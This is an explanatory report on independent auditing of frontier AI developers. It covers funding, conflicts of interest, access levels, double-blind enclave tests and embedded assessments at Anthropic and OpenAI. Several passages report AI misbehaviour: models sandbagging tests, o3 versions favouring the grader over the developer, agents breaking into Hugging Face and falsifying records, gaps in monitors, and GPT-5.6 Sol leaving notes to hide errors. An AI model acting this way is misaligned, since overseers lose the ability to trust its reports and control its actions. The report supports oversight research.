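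Governments can also share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results. They work independently of the sponsors and of each other, so someone who wanted to influence a finding would have to sway both committees.

### A common fund or an insurer

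Several proposals would collect money from all developers and have a third body distribute it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field, and asks frontier developers to pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. However, developers could use their membership in the Forum to influence the fund's priorities, or stop contributing after a damaging report.

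*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compulsory version, in which a law would make developers pay in advance, with fees that reflect the complexity of the evaluation. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay for the work. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator. The administrator would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto this spending.

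How much protection a fund gives depends on how it is set up. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of content, through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot simply take back the $130 million it first put in. The board's members have contracts with the trust rather than with Meta, and separate trustees must consent before anyone ends one. But the trust needs further payments from Meta to continue. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, has more secure funding because companies that refuse to pay its fees face legal action.

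A common fund would shift the pressure to its administrator. Developers could lobby the administrator or press the legislature to cut the fees. Evaluators would also depend on one buyer, so the administrator's ideas about risk could determine which tests anyone runs. Assigning some evaluations at random among qualified teams, and reserving money for unfamiliar methods, would reduce both dangers. The proposal sets aside grants for new entrants and shared methods, though its authors belong to evaluation organisations that could benefit from the grants.

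Insurers may have the best incentives, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. The insurer would then hire the evaluator and would have little use for a flattering report.

This incentive weakens when the possible harm is much larger than the policy's limit. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion and a disaster causes $20 billion in damage, the insurer pays for only 5 per cent of it. The insurer therefore has less reason to commission an expensive test of the worst outcomes than a test of common ones. It may also want to keep a profitable client, and it has no obvious reason to publish what it learns. A law could require high cover and publication of the evaluator's main findings.

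Insurance also depends on existing expertise. Freedman and Hadfield argued in Fortune (2026) that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification would allow an insurance market to develop. If so, insurers cannot be the first to pay for the field. Some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that they are not yet eager to enter this market.

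### When nearly everyone has a tie

A buyer that rejected every candidate who has worked for a developer, held its shares or taken its money would have few competent people left to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. In a specialism with a dozen qualified outsiders, rejecting five could make an effective test impossible, because the remaining team would have no conflicts of interest but little chance of finding the danger.

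The objection holds for a blanket ban, but most ties concern a particular company. A person who left Google last year can test OpenAI's model with less of a conflict of interest than Google's, although OpenAI may object to sharing secrets with a rival's former employee. The buyer can also set different rules for different roles, because producing evidence that others can check requires less independence than deciding what the evidence means.

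Brundage and colleagues propose that, if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task while someone without that tie leads the audit. They admit that the lead might then be only a front for the subcontractor. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

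A lead evaluator's signature helps only if the lead understands the work. Groves and her co-authors argue that mixed teams need people who can explain their methods across disciplines, and that small assurance firms may struggle to afford all the specialists they need. A lead trained as an accountant, for example, will have to take a virologist's reasoning on trust if they cannot follow it. The buyer should ask the proposed lead to explain how the test could fail, and have a second specialist with no tie to the developer repeat a sample of the work.

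Cooling-off periods make evaluators more independent but their knowledge less current. A former employee who left two years ago is probably less loyal to the company but has also missed several generations of models. If they still own shares in the company, waiting doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Six months to a year might be reasonable for a technical specialist, and longer for the person who leads the work and judges the results.

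Certification could eventually bring in people who have never worked for a developer. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on assurance, model evaluation, standards or training, and nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation. They disagreed about who should grant it. Providers such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already certify auditors under their own programmes. The interviewees had a professional interest in the field's success, and a sample this small cannot show whether certified evaluators do better work.

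The interviews also give good reasons to be cautious about certificates. One participant said that methods for testing agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a general certificate might be weak evidence that someone can test an agent. The researchers recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. Another participant complained that a company could comply with parts of a widely used AI management standard by doing either very little or an enormous amount. A certificate based on attendance or paperwork could have the same fault.

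*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that examiners slip test cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are tests. For example, an examiner could hide a known dangerous ability in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. It also suggests periodic recertification, which privacy professionals already undergo every two years. The criteria and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not exist yet, and a certificate of competence would not show that someone is free of conflicts of interest. Certification would give a buyer more candidates to choose from, although at first the examiners would have to come from the same small group of experts.

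## Securing enough access and time for a test

An evaluator with no ties to a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer decides which version the evaluator gets, whether that version refuses dangerous requests, how many copies can run at once and when access ends. These decisions can change the test's result even if nobody at the company edits the evaluator's report.

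In the example, the model broke into 24 of the 40 practice networks. The same tester might have reported 15 if given an earlier version of the model, 12 if allowed only one attempt at each network, or none if the model's refusals had been left on. Each report would be accurate, but the last would make the model look harmless.

Developers have wide discretion over how much access and time they give evaluators. In a document on the OECD's transparency site, Google says it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs more evidence of how close a model is to a capability threshold. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, but no developer has to accept them.

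### What each level of access allows

A tester using the public product can prove that a harmful behaviour exists, and anyone can repeat the test. But the tester often can't explain why a model failed a task, because a refusal, a filter and a lack of ability may look the same from outside. The result also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that modest changes to a product's filters, tools or hidden instructions can alter its risks.

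Early access usually means querying a model on the developer's machines through an interface. The developer can then act on findings before deciding whether to release the model. The findings apply to the released model only if it is the same version the evaluator tested, so the evaluator should get written confirmation of which version it tested and what changed afterwards. Repeating a few tests after release would catch some of the differences.

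Testers can separate a model's ability from its safeguards if they have a version that does not refuse requests. If this version fails a dangerous task, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, testers can repeat the task with the safeguards on to see how much they help. However, a model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training such models on a single correct demonstration of a task consistently brought out what they could do, while better instructions did not do so reliably. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score does not prove sandbagging. To use this technique, testers need permission to train the model as well as question it.

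Reasoning records, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer, can show why it succeeded or failed. A tester may see that it recognised the task from its training, or that it found a solution and decided not to give it. Details of the training can show how such behaviour arose. Apollo Research has proposed three tiers of access to a training run, which MINT Research summarised in August 2026:

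- With intermediate versions of the model, testers can find out whether it pretends to share its developer's aims on the tests they set.
- With the training data and the records of what the model did during training, they can find out whether it also pretended on its real training tasks, where it would have been rewarded for this repeatedly.
- With documents about the developer's decisions, they can find out whether staff responded to a warning sign by training the model to write more acceptable reasoning.

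Apollo argues that a tendency to deceive may peak partway through training and be hidden by the end. It tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version chose what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted 40 per cent of the time, and a late version did so 87 per cent of the time. This shows that training can change such behaviour a great deal, but a single scenario is weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. Apollo also hopes to carry out these assessments itself.

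Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems and staff, which often means working on site, can draw conclusions about the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues give two examples of problems a narrower test would miss. A company may control its best-known product well while its employees use a riskier internal model with broader permissions. Or it may protect its public interface carefully but leave the model's weights exposed.

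The developer can still limit what outsiders examine at this level. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI itself reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. MINT Research notes that the outside investigation did not cover that run.

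### The four assurance levels

Access determines what evidence an auditor can collect, but readers also need to know how much of it the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, grades this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusions, even if they are that the company is dangerous.

| Level | What the audit relies on and covers | Status in January 2026 |
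|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; mainly covers one system | Best existing practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements; takes a broader view of its risks | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
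| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk one of the first AAL-1 audits. The top level is much harder to reach because auditors would have to notice things that a company had deliberately hidden, such as a second model it had trained and never mentioned. Auditors could check for this by comparing the company's computing hardware with the work it says the hardware did. A large unexplained gap might be due to poor record-keeping or a secret training run, and the auditors would need further access to tell which.

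The scale combines how much auditors verify with how much of the company they examine, so a very thorough test of a single model is hard to place on it. A buyer can still use the scale to ask which of the company's statements an evaluator had to take on trust.

### Access and testing time in 2025 and 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users as of December 2025. A few had early or privileged access, and a small but growing number of projects with government institutes had included access to reasoning records or internal documents. Most assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them.

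Sometimes the public cannot tell whether outsiders had any time to test a model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group, records that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro freely available on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. On 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the British institute had taken part in testing, though its silence does not rule out outside testing. The group wants to hold Google to account, but its timeline relies on press reports that others can check.

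The evaluators who complained to Axios in the summer of 2026 had early access, but only for days. How much the short time matters depends on what they want to rule out.

### How many runs fit into five days

Suppose a model has a probability p of failing in any one run, where "failing" might mean deleting a file that the user told it to keep. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

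(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

If a run takes eight hours and 20 can run at once, the evaluator completes 60 runs a day and 300 in five days. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a higher true rate would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

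Small changes in access have a large effect:

| Change to the five-day plan | Runs completed | Upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 1% |
| Ten more days | 900 | 0.3% |
| Two days lost to setting up | 180 | 1.7% |
| Three other testers take equal shares of the connection | 75 | 4% |
| Each run takes 40 hours | 60 | 5% |

The last row will matter more as developers build agents for longer tasks, because the same five days will produce fewer runs. To reach a bound of 0.1 per cent with eight-hour runs, the evaluator needs 3,000 runs, which would take 50 days at 20 runs at once or five days at 200. A developer can therefore make up for a short testing window by providing more computing power, but that doesn't give the evaluator's staff more time to think. At 20 minutes per run, reading the records of 300 runs takes 100 hours.

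A bound of 1 per cent may also be too weak for a widely used product, because it allows up to 10,000 failures in a million similar runs.

The word "similar" matters because the calculation treats the runs as a random sample of the conditions the evaluator cares about. Three hundred clean runs in English, without internet access, are weak evidence of what the model will do in Hindi with a web browser. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, its instructions and the tools connected to it. An attacker will also look for the rare conditions in which the safeguards fail, rather than choose conditions at random.

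The runs may also be less independent than they look. If an evaluator runs each of 30 tasks ten times, and each task either always or never makes the model fail, the repeats add no information. The evaluator then has 30 independent observations instead of 300, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A test loses much of its value if its questions reach a model's training data, and an evaluator who uses a developer's interface sends the questions to the developer in readable form. Governments want tests with questions that models have not seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American testing institute, now called CAISSI. Scale's head of policy said it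 was key that no model had seen the questions. A developer can promise not to record such questions, but the evaluator still has to trust that nobody will make a mistake. The alternative is to give the evaluator a copy of the model, which developers almost never do.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to test a model without the evaluators seeing its weights or Google seeing their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that used this method, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that even the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so outsiders can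 check that nobody has replaced the software.

Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented machine. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both request the signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect.
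4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both upload their confidential material and code, hiding any parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
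7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should get it.

AVERI went first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the engineering consortium MLCommons. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private questions, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

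In AVERI's run, the information was divided as follows:

| | Google DeepMind | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test questions | No | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Findings | Confidential report | Yes | No |

AVERI encrypted its questions, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's account. Brundage, who runs AVERI, said it took no payment for the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by the non-profit that wrote the software, confirms that the same secrecy applied to the Singapore run. Trask and colleagues do not say who graded the answers in that run. Both runs showed the public that the method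 works, but neither led to a published safety score for the model.

The seven steps also gave weaker protection than they appear to. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the proprietary code Google's model used or restrict it to approved functions, because the code would have been too difficult to replace. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the report containing that fingerprint. An enclave is designed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI had to trust the company it was hiding its questions from.

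Such details have mattered in another system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in a service that also relies on secure enclaves. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added harmful code without changing the fingerprint. An audit like this by someone who works for neither party would make the Gemini method more convincing.

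The pilot was still a clear advance on OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. In the 2026 pilot, both sides had real secrets to protect. But Flash-Lite was a small model that had been on the market for a year and fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models would need many connected machines. Nvidia measured the computing overhead at under 5 per cent. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort, which would be a problem for an evaluator with only five days.

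Keeping the questions secret also prevented Google from checking them for mistakes or disputing a particular grade. A third party allowed to see a sample of the questions and answers could make these checks for both sides.

### Developers' objections to deeper access

The Gemini pilot kept both sides' material secret, but it gave the evaluators only questions and answers. Developers have stronger reasons to resist requests for training records or weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, so a developer has good reason not to send copies to a small non-profit with ordinary office security.

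Evaluators can sometimes inspect sensitive material without receiving copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. Reasoning records are harder to protect because a rival could learn about a model's training from a large number of them, even if each record revealed little. Apollo proposes keeping testers on machines that the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes common guidelines for secure evaluation, along with national authorities that could certify or accredit outsiders. Certification would help developers identify careful evaluators, but it would not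 determine how much access evaluators should have.

Another objection is that outside tests delay releases. Apollo replies that evaluators can assess a training run while it is in progress, without delaying the release. This doesn't work for tests of the finished model, which have to fit between the end of training and the release.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits each year and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. Carly Tryens of AVERI argued that such rules require security and privacy in audits but include little detail on how to achieve them. The parties could also dispute what counts as "adequate" time unless they first agree which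 failure rate they want to rule out.

### Protection for uninvited researchers

Many people test models without any agreement with the developer, usually by working with public products. Their main difficulty is legal. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who does this may lose the account needed for the work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, also allows companies to sue and prosecutors to bring charges. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who studies biased answers.

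Brundage and colleagues ask lawmakers and developers for "targeted safe harbors" to protect people who test in good faith and follow established practices. A developer could promise, for instance, not to sue or ban researchers who use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and report what they find. Developers may object that criminals would claim to be researchers. The conditions would partly address this, since they would not protect someone who obtained instructions for a weapon and passed them on. A developer could also suspend a suspicious account immediately and restore it after an appeal, though a slow appeal could end a small research project.

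Publishing a flaw can help attackers as well as the public. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw to the company privately, give it a fixed period to repair it, often 90 days, and then publish, so the company cannot suppress the report.

The same arrangement needs some changes for AI models. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several others, so the researcher may have to tell several developers and agree on a single date with them. Retraining may make the trick less reliable without removing it. If the weights are public, the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. In such cases the researcher could publish the type of flaw and the evidence that it exists, but give the trick's exact wording only to people who need it to test their defences.

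## Placing evaluators inside a developer

Some of the evidence an evaluator needs is available only inside the developer. A company can share documents and provide remote access to a model, but the risk from its own use of AI also depends on which machines its agents can reach, what software monitors them and how quickly anyone reads the warnings. A few engineers may know some of this without having written it down. A developer could build a replica of its systems for outsiders, but the real systems change constantly, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the replica still matched them.

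*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for one in which independent evaluators have about the same access to systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could have this access remotely, but Charnock and colleagues prefer them to work on the premises, where the developer can protect its secrets with company laptops, locked rooms and escorts. Evaluators on site can also ask the people who built a system to explain it, so they gain some of the staff's expertise as well as the developer's data.

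### The first two assessments

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents for harmful behaviour. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. Some of the agents' activity went unmonitored, and the monitors sometimes failed to recognise harmful behaviour. Anthropic fixed one fault less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

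METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If so, a tester with access only to the model would probably have missed it. But the exercise covered only some of the monitors, and METR's public account does not mention testing whether warnings reached a reviewer in time to prevent harm.

The findings contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The public report did not need their approval, but Charnock and colleagues note that it omits some supporting context without marking every omission.

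The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and asked for a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI therefore agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified parts of the record.

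The agents' message board alone had 1.2 million entries. At ten seconds an entry, three people working eight hours a day would need about 139 days to read them. The investigators used other AI agents for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

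Even with these limits, the investigators learned that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring software worked. The incident also showed why a published percentage can mislead. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents escaped. A very small share of unmonitored traffic can include the most dangerous activity, so an outsider needs to see what the monitoring misses as well as how much.

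### Promises and appointments

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team would mainly verify that the company follows its stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-like access on 12 September, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

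In the middle of the month Anthropic appointed Accenture, already a commercial partner, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. OpenAI first set out what it wanted from assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also gives the company some influence over when bad news appears.

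By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In reactions collected by Global Security Mag, John Strand, who owns a security firm, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for, while Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six people were far too few.

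OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked them to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out their terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Scale and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
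| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | One training run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models that stay inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

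The embedded evaluators study important subjects. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Within the one training run it covers, METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

The assessors' access is well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments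 have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

A narrow pilot is a reasonable way to start, and OpenAI chose credible assessors voluntarily. But as thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments checks whether the company does what it says, which Amodei gave as the main purpose of embedding.

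### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, a few weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

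Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who sends an evaluator an internal document may break a rule on sensitive information, and the disagreement is then about whether the rule was reasonable or whether the company enforced it selectively. Settling that would require the messages, the policies and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

Balesni also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His report is second-hand, and he has a grievance. But whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators, because employees know only that colleagues who had worked closely with evaluators lost their jobs. Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that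 Altman had already promised in public. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

Under those terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning about a model, for example, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not publish the story, but it could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

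The rule has a legitimate use, since employees can be mistaken and an assessor should not publish office rumour. But it works badly for unrecorded facts, and evaluators interview staff largely to learn these.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment begins. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is a useful comparison because its terms are unusually public:

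| Question | Recommendation | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls on them, and model alignment | Four claims about whether models try to subvert alignment or control |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as comparable staff, with specific reasons for any refusal | Agreed models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
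| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Four months |
| When do assessments take place? | All the time, with targeted investigations after incidents or major changes | A single pilot in two stages |
| What terms apply? | Editorial control for evaluators, and legal protection for agreed work | OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |
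| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Where do serious concerns go? | A named senior employee, then the board | OpenAI's procedure for oversight and disputes |

Charnock and colleagues chose monitoring, security controls and alignment as a minimum because recent incidents exposed weaknesses in them, evaluators can already study them, and outsiders can see little of them. Evaluators assessing monitoring check whether the monitors cover the agents' important activity, recognise harmful behaviour and warn a reviewer in time. Security controls matter when monitoring fails, since an unwatched agent can do little damage if it cannot reach the internet or the company's most sensitive systems. A developer's own alignment tests can miss a serious problem. Anthropic's automated tests, for example, did not detect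 severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders with the same tools as Anthropic's researchers could give a second opinion.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators test systems, talk to staff and read documents, because each method can expose errors in the others. For example, a policy might require someone to review every warning within an hour, while the logs record delays of three days. An engineer could then explain that the reviewers have been working on a release. An evaluator who had read only the policy would report that the review process works.

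A fixed period is easier for both sides to plan, but it may end before evaluators have understood the systems. A flexible period lets them follow up surprising findings, although the two sides may disagree about when the work is done. Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent presence because developers change their models, tools and safeguards so often that findings quickly go out of date.

If evaluators cannot stay permanently, they and the developer have to decide when visits take place. Assessments held only at the developer's request may cluster when it expects a good result. Regular visits avoid this but give the developer time to prepare. Visits triggered by an incident or a major change use scarce evaluators where they are most useful, provided the developer reports the trigger honestly. Unannounced visits, which are normal in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, show ordinary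 conditions best, but they are expensive to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. As a temporary measure, Charnock and colleagues would combine regular visits with extra ones after major events.

Written terms protect both sides. Evaluators need to know that the developer cannot cut off their access if they find something awkward, or sue them for a test it had agreed to. The developer needs to know what happens to its secrets. Confidential documents may still have to be disclosed in court proceedings. A federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators warn the developer of any demand for disclosure and ask the court to protect sensitive material.

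Evaluators can publish nothing, a detailed report, or something in between. A bare statement that a review took place could do harm if readers assume the company passed. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports because readers can judge the evidence for themselves. They would let developers remove sensitive information only on narrow grounds, and evaluators would say whether the cuts affect the conclusions. In the summer, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Developers should also publish which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others.

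METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for when the developer does nothing about a warning, and the quick repair did not show whether Anthropic would have accepted an expensive one. Sending a warning to a named senior employee makes it harder for the team that caused the problem to keep it to themselves. The board is a second route, because that employee may have too little authority or a reason to downplay the finding. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for exceptional cases, but expect developers to resist this while assessments are voluntary. They do not define what makes a concern serious enough for the board, so evaluators and developers could end up arguing about it when a problem is urgent.

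These recommendations rest mainly on practice in other industries and on two short assessments. Nobody has yet shown that a team based permanently at an AI developer would find more than evaluators making a series of good visits, though rapid change is a strong argument for a permanent team.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, the officials who check whether banks are sound. The largest American banks have had resident examiners for years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, keeps a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets.

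Embedded evaluators differ from bank examiners most in their powers. A federal statute lets bank examiners examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot choose its examiners or end the examination early. An embedded evaluator has only the rights in its contract, which the developer can decline to renew. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, but the regulator can order a bank to correct the problems they find. Evaluators cannot order corrections, but they can partly make up for this by publishing critical reports, which are one of their few ways to pressure the developer.

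Krell argued in Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank supervision counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Nuclear power is a more encouraging example, since the American regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But a plant changes slowly and its inspectors follow a large body of written rules, while six people at an AI developer also have to invent many of their tests.

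Bank examiners and AI evaluators who work inside the institutions they assess can come to adopt those institutions' point of view. They share offices with the staff, hear them explain every problem and may hope to work there one day, which is how capture often starts. Bank supervisors rotate examiners to limit familiarity, and some senior examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend both measures for AI, and would extend the waiting period to jobs with a developer's competitors so that evaluators do not take secrets to them.

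Rotation is hard to copy in such a small field. Suppose an evaluator keeps six people at a developer, and each spends one year there and the next elsewhere. It would need 12 people for one developer and 48 for four, about as many as METR's entire staff. A bank regulator can bring in examiners who have spent their careers at other banks, whereas a new AI evaluator would know little about the developer's systems and might still have friends there.

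### How far the safeguards answer the critics

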